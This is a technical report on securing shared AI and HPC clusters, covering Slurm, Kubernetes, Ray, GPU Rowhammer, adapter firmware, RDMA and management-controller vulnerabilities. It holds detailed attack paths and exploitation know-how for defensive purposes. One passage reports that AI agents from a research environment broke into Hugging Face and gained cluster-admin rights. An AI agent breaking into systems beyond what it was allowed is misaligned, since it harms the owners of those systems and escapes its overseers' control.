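SchedMD released Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8 and 25.05.9 on 2 September 2026 to fix a group of security flaws. According to Wickberg's release notice, customers with support contracts could request patches starting 19 August, two weeks earlier.

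CVE-2026-65108 is the most serious for anyone who lets outsiders submit jobs. An oversized setting in a job's environment, which the user controls, could overflow memory in slurmstepd. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* specifies that slurmstepd is running as root when this happens. Debian describes the flaw as a heap overflow and Slurm's changelog lists it as a stack overflow, but the fix is the same. Neither states outright that an attacker could run code, but operators should assume that one could until they have updated.

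Slurm gives operators fewer rights than administrators, but Debian's *CVE-2026-65140* describes how an operator could alter administrator accounts through the accounting database. Someone who stole an operator's login might therefore gain an administrator's rights.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What it could yield | What it could mean for the fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25506 (MUNGE) | An account on a server | A false identity, including root's | Use of adapters on every server that trusts the key |
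| CVE-2026-65108 | Permission to run a job | Code running as root on the job's servers | Full control of those servers' adapters |
| CVE-2026-65140 | An operator account | Administrative rights in Slurm | Jobs on servers the attacker should not use |
| CVE-2026-65107 | Permission to run a job | A file written to a forbidden location | None directly, but the file might lead to code on the server |
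| CVE-2026-65109 | Permission to run containers through Slurm | Deletion of other people's files on a server | A stopped job, but no new access |
| CVE-2026-65139 | Access to the accounting service | Unsafe database queries | None directly, but altered records might give administrative rights |

None of these flaws gives an attacker InfiniBand's M_Keys or a UFM login. If the SMP firewall is on and locked, even root on a compute server cannot change the partition tables. On Slingshot, root is more dangerous because it can create CXI services. Administrative rights in Slurm's database do not let a user change the VNI settings, which are in Slurm's configuration file.

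Operators who install Slurm from a Linux distribution may have to wait longer for fixes. Debian fixed its current stable release by adding the patches to version 24.11.5, whose series is not on SchedMD's list of fixed versions. Its previous release, which has version 22.05.8, was still vulnerable when Debian published the records. On 4 September, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-65139* (2026) showed that Ubuntu had not yet assessed that flaw in three of its releases. Administrators should check the distribution's own security record, because the version number alone may not show whether a package is fixed.

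### How Kubernetes hands out adapters and GPUs

Kubernetes starts programs in pods, groups of containers that run together on one server. It controls users through roles, which list what their holders may do with each kind of object, such as creating pods or reading passwords. A role applies either to a single namespace, which is a named group of objects, or to the whole cluster.

Unless the cluster has a policy against it, a user with permission to create pods can create a privileged pod that has access to all the server's devices, or one that can read and change the server's own files. Either may give the user control of the server.

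*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's research environment broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents obtained the cluster-admin role, which has full rights over a cluster, on several of the company's Kubernetes clusters. Those clusters had no policy to reject privileged pods or pods that used the server's files.

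A device plugin gives ordinary pods access to hardware. It runs on each server and reports, for example, eight GPUs and eight adapters to the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on that server. A pod requests a number of devices, Kubernetes finds a server with enough free devices, and the kubelet makes them available inside the container.

This system counts adapters but normally doesn't check which partitions they belong to. Suppose tenants A and B share a server whose eight adapters are all in A's partition. If B's pod requests one adapter and gets it, B can exchange packets with A's other 63 adapters without anyone having changed a partition. The operator can prevent this by setting B's quota for those adapters to zero. Keeping the tenants on separate servers is safer still.

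Dynamic resource allocation is a newer method that lets a pod describe the device it needs in a "resource claim". Kubernetes chooses a suitable device, and a driver prepares it for the pod. The operator can use roles to limit who can create claims and a policy to limit what they can request.

CoreWeave, a cloud provider, uses this method for IMEX channels. In its example, a job runs on 18 servers in one rack, and a placement rule keeps all the job's pods within one NVLink partition. The user writes that rule in the job description, so it helps the job run correctly but does not protect anyone from a hostile user.

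Kubernetes can also assign VNIs on Slingshot. In *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, Friese and colleagues (2025) built a service that reserves a VNI when a user marks a job as needing one. While Kubernetes creates the container, a network plugin creates a CXI service tied to that container. If the plugin cannot get a VNI, the container does not start.

*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) describes a working system that uses this design and can give each marked job an exclusive VNI. But the plugin does nothing for containers that are not marked to receive one. The operator still has to turn off Slingshot's default service, or these containers might be able to share its two VNIs. The plugin also has to keep running until the last container ends, or it will not clean up the services it created.

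### Why a namespace is a weak tenant boundary

Namespaces organise what users can see and change through Kubernetes. They can stop tenant A's staff from deleting tenant B's pods, but they do not give the two tenants separate hardware. On a shared server, both tenants' containers use the same operating system kernel and GPU and adapter drivers. A flaw that lets a program escape its container can therefore expose the other tenant.

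Kubernetes network policies usually filter traffic in the server's operating system, which RDMA bypasses, so a policy that blocks all ordinary connections between two pods may still let their RDMA traffic through.

Nanos and colleagues tested a cloud provider that used vCluster, which gives each tenant a separate Kubernetes control plane. But the provider still ran different tenants' workloads on the same servers. They could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical servers from inside one tenant.

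The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, and its network policies did not block connections by default as they should have. Every server's kubelet was also reachable from the Internet. The testers identified three possible ways to run code in another tenant's environment, built one in an afternoon, and demonstrated it on a second tenant account they controlled. The provider eventually fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

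vCluster replied that the provider had ignored its documentation. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) says that "Shared Nodes", the mode the provider used, suits teams within one company. Cloud providers should use "Private Nodes", in which each tenant has its own servers. Even then, vCluster adds, the operator has to put each tenant's servers on a separate network.

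vCluster has a commercial interest in this defence. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds, and vCluster advertises that the rating criteria mention it by name. But the testers also blamed the provider for going against vCluster's documentation, so there is little dispute about the cause.

vCluster says that Private Nodes became generally available in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of the cluster's software, it may not have had that mode. The provider would then have had to upgrade, as it should have done anyway, before it could follow the current advice.

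In the example cluster, the safest arrangement is to give tenant A its own control plane and its own 8 servers, and to put only those servers' 64 adapters in A's partition. A flaw in Kubernetes might then give an attacker access to everything on A's servers, but it would not by itself connect those servers to B's.

### How attackers took over Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. It accepts jobs through a web service, and if that service doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it can run code on the cluster. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how attackers exploited clusters with no login requirement in a campaign that was still active in November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells security software, and had reported earlier attacks of the same kind in March 2024.

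The attackers searched the Internet for Ray clusters and submitted jobs to those that accepted them. They then used Ray's scheduling to send their program to every machine in the cluster, so they did not need another vulnerability to spread. They also used captured clusters to search for new ones.

The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency. They limited their share of the processors to about 60 per cent and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring, so the owners might not notice. They also stole database passwords and used some machines to attack websites.

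It is less clear whether the attackers stole AI models. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a server that gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, but they say only that the attackers could have taken such material. Wiz, another security company, lists models and datasets among what the attackers stole, but its summary gives no separate evidence.

The published numbers are also easy to misread:

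| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | Ray servers exposed to the Internet at the time of the earlier research |
| Over 200,000, or more than 230,000 | Ray servers exposed in November 2025 |
| More than 1,000 | Active machines in one compromised cluster |
| No figure | All the machines that the attackers infected |

Lumelsky and Elbaz give both of the larger figures in the same article without explaining the difference. Neither is a count of infections. Some of the exposed servers were honeypots, set up by researchers to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. The number of infected machines is also hard to estimate from the number of exposed servers, because one server can control a cluster of thousands of machines.

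Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a vulnerability. They say that Ray belongs in a "strictly-controlled network environment" and that its users must provide security and isolation outside the cluster. For this reason, they had not directly fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-48022, when Lumelsky and Elbaz published their report. Their position is consistent with Ray's purpose, which is to run whatever code its users submit. But the attacks show that many users missed the warning or did not follow it, and installing the latest version did not protect them.

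Lumelsky and Elbaz report no attempt to reprogram a fabric. Mining needs little communication between machines, so the attackers had no obvious reason to try. A thief or saboteur who entered the same way would have more use for the fabric. If tenant A exposed a Ray cluster spanning its 8 servers, an intruder could run code on all of them and might be able to use their 64 adapters. A correctly configured partition would still stop the intruder from reaching tenant B's adapters.

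Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend keeping Ray on a private network behind a firewall. If people outside that network need Ray's dashboard, the operator should put it behind a proxy that requires a login. Anyscale, which develops Ray, provides a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the Internet.

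## Containing a compromised server: drivers, containers and adapters

When an intruder submits a job to an exposed Ray cluster on tenant A's servers, the job runs as an ordinary process, often inside a container. That process can already use whatever adapters A gave it. To reach another tenant or change what the fabric permits, the intruder normally has to get past the container, the server's kernel and the adapter's firmware. The switch port then checks whatever the adapter sends.

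| Boundary the attacker crosses | What the attacker gains | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Other containers' data on the same server, and often root | Locked adapter settings, partition or VLAN checks |
| Kernel and drivers | Every process, GPU and adapter on the server | Signed firmware, locked adapter settings, partition or VLAN checks |
| Adapter firmware | Possibly that adapter's keys, its SMP firewall and its own partition check | Checks at the switch port, other devices' M_Keys |
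| Switch | Traffic through the switch and, on RoCE, the tenant boundaries it enforces | On InfiniBand, the receiving adapter's partition check |

A container shares its server's kernel, so an attacker who escapes it often gains root and crosses the first two boundaries at once. On bare metal, a tenant's administrators already have root, so the adapter and the switch have to withstand a hostile root user anyway.

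### Which device files a container should receive

A Linux program reaches a driver by opening a device file. Wang and colleagues list three kinds of device file that accept RDMA control commands. A process uses a "uverbs" file to create queue pairs and register memory, a connection manager file to help set up connections, and a "umad" file to send and receive raw management datagrams.

A process with only the uverbs file can use the network, but the partition table and remote keys limit what it can reach. With the umad file, it can compose the same kinds of packets as a subnet manager or a diagnostic tool. Los Alamos found that users with this access could disable ports or start a rogue manager. M_Keys and the SMP firewall prevent most of that, but the process could still flood the subnet administrator with requests.

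Linux normally reserves the umad file for root, but that protects little if an operator puts the file into a container whose program runs as root. Operators can do this by accident when they give a container the whole directory of InfiniBand device files, and a privileged container receives every device on the server. On tenant A's servers, a training container that uses all eight adapters should have eight uverbs files (assuming one port per adapter), perhaps the connection manager's file, and no umad files. An auditor can check this by listing the devices inside a running container.

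The kernel checks a file's permissions when a process opens it. A child process inherits its parent's open files, and one process can hand an open file to another. Tightening the permissions therefore doesn't cut off jobs that are already running, and the operator has to restart them.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit escape

A container can't use a GPU on its own because the driver's files and devices are on the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes them available as the container starts, and some of the toolkit's code runs on the host with elevated privileges. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in that startup code that could let an attacker run code with those privileges and escape the container.

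AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists toolkit version 1.17.8 and GPU Operator version 25.3.1 as fixed. The GPU Operator installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. The same releases also fix a second flaw, CVE-2025-23267. Clusters that get the toolkit through the operator need the operator's update, because upgrading a package on the server may leave the operator's copy unchanged.

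How much a container escape matters for the fabric depends on which tenants use the server. If only tenant A uses it, the intruder gains eight adapters that can exchange packets with A's other 56, though the original container may already have had that access. If tenant B's containers also run there, the intruder can read B's memory and use any adapter assigned to B.

### Memory errors on a GPU that lead to root

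An attacker can also reach root through the GPU, without exploiting a flaw in any container software. Rapid, repeated access to one row of cells in a memory chip can flip bits in a neighbouring row, a weakness called Rowhammer. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it in *GPUBreach* on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs flipped bits, was off.

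The attack gave an unprivileged GPU program access to all of the GPU's memory by flipping a bit in the page tables, which record what memory each program may use. The researchers read another process's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

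The attack then moved from the GPU to the host. The host had its IOMMU enabled, which limits the host memory a device can access, but the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's buffers. In dozens of places, the driver used values from those buffers without checking them, and one of these flaws led to root access. This step worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on two other GPU models, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, but only with simulated memory errors, because neither card produced real ones.

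ECC would have stopped GPUBreach. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA cited research showing that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". That advice is now out of date. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 45 for GPUBreach. With so many errors, several are likely to fall close together.

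ECC on these cards repairs one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detects two. Three wrong bits can look like one, and the card then repairs the block incorrectly and keeps running. On an A6000 with ECC on, the GPUThor campaign caused 94 detected errors and one undetected error in four banks of memory. The undetected error let the attacker gain root on the host even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU kept running for up to 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to gain root only if the IOMMU was off. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

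| Hardware | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 (GDDR6) | Bit flips and a successful page-table attack | Crashes, and root on the host |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 (GDDR6) | Bit flips and a successful page-table attack | Not tested, because the cloud provider did not offer ECC |
| The HBM, GDDR6X and newer GDDR6 cards tested | No bit flips | No result |

Large training accelerators generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and neither attack has been shown to work on them. GPUThor found no bit flips on the HBM cards it tested, but that doesn't prove HBM is immune. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the GPU generations that Rowhammer may affect, and both include training accelerators. Even so, operators have no evidence yet for treating HBM accelerators as broken.

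Workstation cards still matter if a cluster has some for development or visualisation, because an attacker with root on such a server also controls its adapters. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. ECC takes up about 6 per cent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent, which may explain why the providers left it off.

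OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, tells its members that NVIDIA's August guidance is to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, review which tenants share GPUs, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. GPUThor has no CVE number, so scanners that look only for CVEs will miss it. A driver update alone doesn't fix it. According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the path to the host. This is true of the detected errors but too optimistic about the undetected one.

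Monitoring also has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that the card doesn't retire a damaged row if the error goes undetected. On GDDR6 cards, the safest policy is to keep untrusted users off any server that holds someone else's data.

Even a failed attempt to gain root can stop work. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one detected error an hour, and each one killed every program on the card, which then needed a reset. The researchers estimate that a cloud server under this attack would lose about 5.5 hours a day.

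### What root on the host can still change

Root can replace the drivers, read every process's memory and remote keys, and change the GUID an adapter reports. Root can also change any adapter setting that the operator has not locked. Root should not be able to install altered firmware, because the manufacturer signs each firmware image with a private key and the adapter checks the signature before it accepts the image.

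A signature proves where firmware came from, not that it is free of bugs. An old image with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the adapter also needs to refuse downgrades. The signature check doesn't cover settings, so an adapter running genuine firmware with its SMP firewall turned off still passes. Oracle therefore locks that setting as well as requiring signed firmware.

Several recent flaws show how root, or less than root, might get around these protections:

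| Flaw | Affected product | Access needed | Possible result | Fixed in general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23256 | BlueField | Local access | Unauthorised changes to the configuration | 45.1020 |
| CVE-2025-23299 | BlueField and ConnectX | High privileges | Code execution | 46.1006 |
| CVE-2025-23350 | BlueField and ConnectX | A virtual function | Code execution on the adapter | 46.3008 |

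ConnectX is NVIDIA's main line of adapters, and BlueField is its line of DPUs. The UAE Cyber Security Council issued an advisory on the configuration flaw, and AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists the versions that fix it. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) covers CVE-2025-23262, another ConnectX flaw from the same NVIDIA bulletin.

The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) places CVE-2025-23299 in the management interface. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) rates the impact as medium, which makes sense for a company's own servers, where an attacker with high privileges already controls the machine. The rating is too low for rented bare metal, where tenants legitimately have root and the locked firewall exists to keep them from changing how the adapter behaves.

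On the three long-term support branches, the releases that fix CVE-2025-23256 also fix CVE-2025-23299. On the general branch, version 45.1020 fixes only CVE-2025-23256, so administrators need to check which version each adapter runs.

The host's driver package, NVIDIA's DOCA-Host (an older equivalent is Mellanox OFED), has had flaws too. CVE-2025-23263 could let an attacker in a virtual machine gain privileges and disrupt its VLAN. AhnLab lists fixed DOCA-Host releases on three branches, the newest being 3.0.0-058001. In *DSA-2026-108* (2026), Dell rates the flaw as high and tells PowerEdge owners to install 3.2.1-044000 or later. The versions probably differ because Dell doesn't distribute every NVIDIA release. A server with NVIDIA's earlier fix may therefore look vulnerable when checked against Dell's list.

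Updating DOCA-Host protects an operator who runs the host and rents out virtual machines. On bare metal, the tenant chooses the driver and could install an old one, so the operator can't rely on the host's software to isolate tenants.

### Virtual functions and flaws in adapter firmware

Operators who rent out virtual machines often divide one adapter among several of them. Each machine receives a virtual function, a share of the adapter that appears to it as a separate device. The host keeps the physical function, which its administrator uses to create the virtual functions and set their network permissions. An attacker with root on the host can change those permissions for every virtual machine on the server.

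A virtual machine sends commands directly to its virtual function, so the firmware has to handle commands from tenants safely. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's record of a flaw in this handling, which scores 9.0 out of 10. A user with access to a virtual function could make the firmware write outside its intended memory and might then run code on the adapter. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same words and with the same score. NVIDIA published both on 1 July 2026.

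Signed firmware doesn't prevent this, because the attacker takes over a genuine image while it runs. The flaws may also affect bare-metal rentals that use no virtual machines. A tenant with root might be able to create a virtual function and use it to bypass the operator's locked settings and get into the adapter. Operators can reduce that risk by turning virtual functions off where nobody needs them and locking that setting too. They should also install new firmware before a server goes to its next tenant, since they may have no access to it during the rental.

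BlueField-3 had a separate flaw in the same month. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* describes CVE-2026-65094, which also scores 9.0. It is a memory error in Virtio-Net, the component that presents standard virtual network cards to virtual machines. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists the versions in NVIDIA's update of 28 July, among them 24.10.50 and 25.10.6. These appear to be versions of a software component rather than the adapter's firmware, so they are probably not comparable with firmware versions such as 46.3008.

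If an attacker runs code on one of tenant A's adapters, the SMP firewall and the adapter's own partition check may no longer work. The attacker may also be able to read the adapter's M_Key, which would expose the whole fabric unless each port has its own key. The switch port should still drop packets marked with tenant B's partition key if the operator has turned on partition checks in the switches. On RoCE, the port's VLAN settings do the same job.

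### Weaknesses in RDMA's memory protection

Where the fabric lets two machines communicate, the remote key is the main protection left for their memory. A remote key has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, but *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that the adapters and drivers it examined generated keys predictably and numbered queue pairs in sequence. An attacker could therefore guess likely values instead of trying them all. The packets also carried no proof of who had sent them, so a forged packet with the right numbers could pass as genuine.

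Some of the weaknesses came from applications. If a server program put all its clients' connections in one protection domain, any client could use a key meant for another. Programmers can avoid this by giving each client its own domain and registering only the memory that the client needs.

These findings are five years old, and newer adapters or drivers may generate keys less predictably. The lack of authentication is harder to fix because it is part of the protocol. Operators should therefore treat the remote key as protection against a tenant's own mistakes and rely on partitions or VLANs to block access by other tenants.

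### Limiting how much of an adapter one tenant can use

Even when all permissions are correct, a tenant can harm its neighbours by filling a shared adapter's small on-chip memory. Wang and colleagues built MTRDMA, which uses quotas to prevent this. When a program asks to create a queue pair or register memory, a small library inside the program checks the tenant's quota. The library refuses the request if the tenant has used up its share, and otherwise passes it to the ordinary RDMA library. Data transfers skip this check, so they run at nearly full speed.

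They tested it on ConnectX-6 adapters with a 100-gigabit RoCE link, attacking three kinds of on-chip record. The figures are the victim's throughput in gigabits per second.

| What the attacker used up | Before the attack | Without quotas | With quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue pair records | 91.52 | 5.00 | 91.45 |
| Memory region records | 90.40 | 21.40 | 90.29 |
| Receive queue entries | 92.55 | 9.61 | 92.55 |

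In the queue pair attack, the victim's loss fell from 94.5 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Two existing systems that share out bandwidth left the victim with losses of 88.4 and 87.3 per cent, because they act only after the queue pairs exist.

Linux has its own limit, but it counts queue pairs, memory regions and other RDMA objects together. With a cap of 20 objects, the attacker could sustain only eight queue pairs, and the victim lost about 30 per cent of its throughput, apparently to ordinary competition for the link. But the same cap left a key-value store with only 13 of the 1,000 memory regions it needed. Raising the cap enough for the store would also let an attacker create 100 queue pairs.

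Queue-pair quotas are hard to set for training jobs. The ConnectX-6's memory starts to overflow at somewhere between 50 and 100 queue pairs per port, and the tenants' combined quotas have to stay below that. If tenant A ran one process per adapter and every process connected to every other, each adapter would need 63 queue pairs. A quota of 20 would stop the job from starting, while a quota of 63 could let the tenant use up most of a shared adapter's capacity. Communication libraries often open fewer connections, so operators should measure a real job first.

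Wang and colleagues also ran five tests with between 64 and 256 tenant processes on one adapter. Each process repeatedly created and destroyed a queue pair for ten seconds. All 253,141 attempts succeeded, and the tenants got almost equal shares. The typical time to create a queue pair rose from about 5 milliseconds with 64 tenants to 25 with 256, but it rose just as much without MTRDMA. The tests show that the accounting can keep up with 256 tenants, but not that MTRDMA can protect that many from an attack, because the tests included no attack. The quota of 10 queue pairs per tenant would also have allowed 2,560 in total, far more than the adapter can hold without slowing down.

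MTRDMA is also easier to bypass than a check in the kernel, because its library runs inside the tenant's own program. In one test, a tenant bypassed the library and created 19 queue pairs before the kernel's cap stopped it. MTRDMA detected the discrepancy about a second later. Wang and colleagues therefore call it "a resource containment mechanism, not a security isolation primitive". MTRDMA depends on the operator controlling the host's kernel, so a bare-metal tenant could remove it.

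It doesn't cover virtual machines that control a virtual function directly, because their requests never pass through the host's software. Virtual functions alone don't solve the problem, because they still share the adapter's on-chip memory. The simplest protection for tenants with such virtual machines is an adapter of their own, which tenant A already has because it rents whole servers.

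## Separating management controllers and provisioning systems from tenants

Every server that tenant A rents contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), which the operator uses to restart or repair the server remotely. Tenant A should never be able to reach it. Whoever controls a BMC can replace the server's operating system and so bypass every check in the kernel and the container software. The provisioning system controls more than a BMC does, because it manages all the BMCs and sets which networks each server joins.

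### What a BMC can do to its server

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts. Moore explains in *Lights Out* (2026), a conference talk on BMC security, that the BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power. Shutting down the server or reinstalling its operating system leaves the BMC running.

| Function | Ordinary use | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Power control | Restart a frozen server | Stop a training job |
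| Remote screen, keyboard and serial console | Repair a server that will not start | Change the startup settings to gain root |
| Virtual USB drive | Install an operating system | Start the server from the attacker's own system |
| Firmware updates | Fix flaws | Install firmware that survives a reinstallation |

Some BMCs can also access a running server's memory. Moore cites 2019 research in which HPE's iLO 4 controller could read and write part of that memory without logging in to the server, and the operating system could not detect it.

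### From a BMC to the fabric

A BMC has no connection to the data fabric, so an attacker who controls one has to go through the server to reach it. The attacker could boot one of tenant A's servers from a virtual USB drive, become root and use the server's adapters within A's partition. As with any other root user, a locked SMP firewall and the partition checks should keep the attacker out of other tenants' partitions.

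Partitions help much less if the attacker controls BMCs in several tenants' servers. Suppose the cluster has 16 tenants with 8 servers each, and all 128 BMCs share one administrator password. An attacker who learns the password can get root inside every tenant's partition by taking over only 16 servers, one per tenant. This doesn't change any partitions, so comparing the partition lists with the operator's records would not reveal the attack.

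| Server whose BMC the attacker controls | What the attacker could reach |
|---|---|
| One of tenant A's servers | A's 64 adapters |
| One server from each of the 16 tenants | All 1,024 adapters, without changing a partition |
| The UFM server | The partition lists and keys for the whole fabric |
| The provisioning system's server | Every server's network memberships, and possibly the BMC logins |

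The BMCs of the UFM and provisioning servers therefore need the strictest protection, although neither server does any training.

### What NVIDIA found in BMC firmware

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers examined a firmware package that many data centre servers use. They worked from a firmware image without source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. According to Moore's history of the field, Tereshkin and Zabrocki of NVIDIA presented the work in 2023.

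| Weakness | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| The login process revealed valid usernames and password hashes | Network access to the BMC | Material for guessing passwords |
| The BMC stored encrypted passwords next to their keys | A BMC login | Every username and password |
| An undocumented interface could read and change a program's memory | A BMC login | Sensitive files and deep access to the BMC |
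| A buffer overflow in the login code | Network access to the BMC | Code running on the BMC, without a login |
| An interface could write to the server's startup flash memory | Control of the BMC | The ability to turn off Secure Boot |

The same kinds of mistake recurred. The firmware protected its secrets poorly, left powerful functions on by default, and lacked standard protections against memory errors, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. NVIDIA says the lack of those protections made the exploits easier to write, though having them wouldn't have removed the bugs.

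The researchers also got from the BMC into the server by using the remote console to change the startup settings, which gave them a command line without a password. Secure Boot, which lets a server start only signed software, was off in that test. They then confirmed that the BMC could turn it off by writing to the startup flash memory. A password on the server's firmware settings would stop someone from turning off Secure Boot in the settings menu, but probably not from writing to the flash directly.

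The study covered one package and did not go beyond the server, so it does not show an attack on a fabric. American Megatrends (AMI), which makes the firmware, has since patched the flaws, but BMC firmware still has many others. Moore used language models to analyse firmware from 40 vendors, and in 2026 reported 123 confirmed findings and had drafted advisories for eight vendors.

A firmware update can't properly fix the leak of password hashes, because the leak is part of IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers. A BMC that follows the IPMI specification sends anyone who supplies a valid username a value calculated from that user's password. The attacker can then test guesses on another computer, where the BMC cannot lock the account. At a billion guesses a second, trying all 62^8 passwords of eight letters and digits takes about two and a half days, while trying all those of sixteen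 takes about 1.5 trillion years. Operators should use long random passwords and turn off IPMI over the network where they don't need it.

### The AMI login bypass that attackers have used

In March 2025, Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security, disclosed CVE-2024-54085. Cyber Security News (2026) describes it as a remote authentication bypass in MegaRAC SPx, AMI's BMC firmware. An attacker who can reach a vulnerable BMC can access it without a password. Moore gives its severity as 10.0 out of 10.

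The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. It lists only flaws with evidence of exploitation, so operators should treat the threat as real. But CISA does not name victims in its listings, and no public account seems to connect this flaw with an AI cluster.

AMI supplies its firmware to server manufacturers, so an operator normally has to wait for the manufacturer's update. Until then, the main protection is keeping attackers from reaching the BMC.

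### Why a separate management network can still leave a way in

The bypass works through the Host Interface of Redfish, a newer, web-based way to manage servers. This interface connects a BMC to its own server, so a bare-metal tenant with root might be able to attack a vulnerable BMC from inside the server, without using the management network.

Moore describes several such internal paths. Many servers have a private network link between the operating system and the BMC, which a switch firewall cannot block because the traffic never leaves the server. Servers also have an internal command channel. On OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, a root user on the server can use this channel to change BMC accounts and passwords without a BMC login. OpenBMC has a filter that limits these commands, but the operator has to turn it on.

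Some older BMC chips also let the server read and write all of the BMC's memory, though firmware can block this access. The flaw, CVE-2019-6260, became public in January 2019, and Moore says manufacturers kept shipping affected parts for years.

A BMC may have its own network port or share one with the server. If they share one, both use the same cable and switch port, and firewall rules written for the server may leave the BMC reachable from the tenant's network. A management command can switch a BMC between the two arrangements, so a wiring plan doesn't prove which one is in use.

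NVIDIA says NICo keeps tenants out of the BMC and the server's firmware settings, but an operator should test this on every server model by logging in as root on a server set up for a tenant and trying each internal path to them.

### How a DPU keeps network rules away from the tenant

Because a bare-metal tenant can turn off any firewall in its server's operating system, NICo enforces the front-end network's rules on the DPU. All the server's front-end traffic passes through the DPU, which checks it even if the tenant replaces the server's driver. The DPU keeps a separate routing table for each tenant's private cloud, labels each packet with that cloud's number, and drops packets addressed to the management networks.

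The DPU also answers the server's requests for a network address. NVIDIA's *Overview and Components* explains that these requests never reach the physical network behind the DPU, so a tenant cannot use them to interfere with the systems there.

This arrangement works only while the operator controls the DPU. If tenant B could log in to it, B could delete the rule that blocks the management networks or attach the server to A's private cloud. The operator has to keep the DPU's management port off the tenant's network and stop the server from administering the DPU over the internal connection between them.

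A compromised DPU can also threaten the server it protects. In *Bootkit in Front of a Bootkit*, presented at a security conference in 2026, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. They installed malicious code that loads before the DPU's operating system, then used the DPU to attack the server's memory. A correctly configured IOMMU on the server may block the memory attack.

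On an InfiniBand cluster, NICo's DPUs protect only the front-end network. An attacker who controlled the DPU in one of B's servers could join A's private cloud on that network, but would not gain A's partition key.

### What a provisioning controller can change

Besides assigning servers to tenants, NICo discovers hardware, manages firmware, sets up DPUs and cleans servers between tenants, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's guide lists "the machine is untrustworthy" as one of NICo's design principles. This is a sensible assumption when tenants have root access.

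NICo's documentation confirms that it can change tenant boundaries on all three networks:

| Network | What NICo can change | How | What it does not set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end Ethernet | A server's private cloud and firewall rules | Software on the DPU | The physical network underneath |
| InfiniBand | Which adapters belong to which partition | UFM | M_Keys, and whether members are full or limited |
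| NVLink | Which GPUs belong to which partition | NVLink's management software | IMEX settings on the servers |

An intruder in NICo could therefore reach further than one in UFM, which controls only InfiniBand. The intruder could also get past some of the limits in the last column by stealing NICo's login to UFM. NVIDIA's partition guide tells operators to give NICo a UFM account that can read ports and partitions and can create, change or delete partitions, which is safer than the administrator account in NVIDIA's setup example. NICo also has a setting that skips the check of UFM's certificate. It is for development only, because without the check an attacker could pose as UFM and perhaps capture the login.

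Tenants need to reach NICo's web interface to manage their own partitions. The emergency command that removes a server from UFM's partitions is available only through a separate administrative interface, which the operator can close to tenants completely.

### The September 2026 flaws in NICo

On 22 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in NICo. According to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), they affect all versions up to 1.9, and version 2.0 fixes them.

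| Flaw | Problem | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65113 | Hard-coded credentials | Critical (9.8) |
| CVE-2026-65114 | No authentication for an important function | High |
| CVE-2026-65121 | Faulty authentication | High |
| CVE-2026-65128 | SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database query | High |
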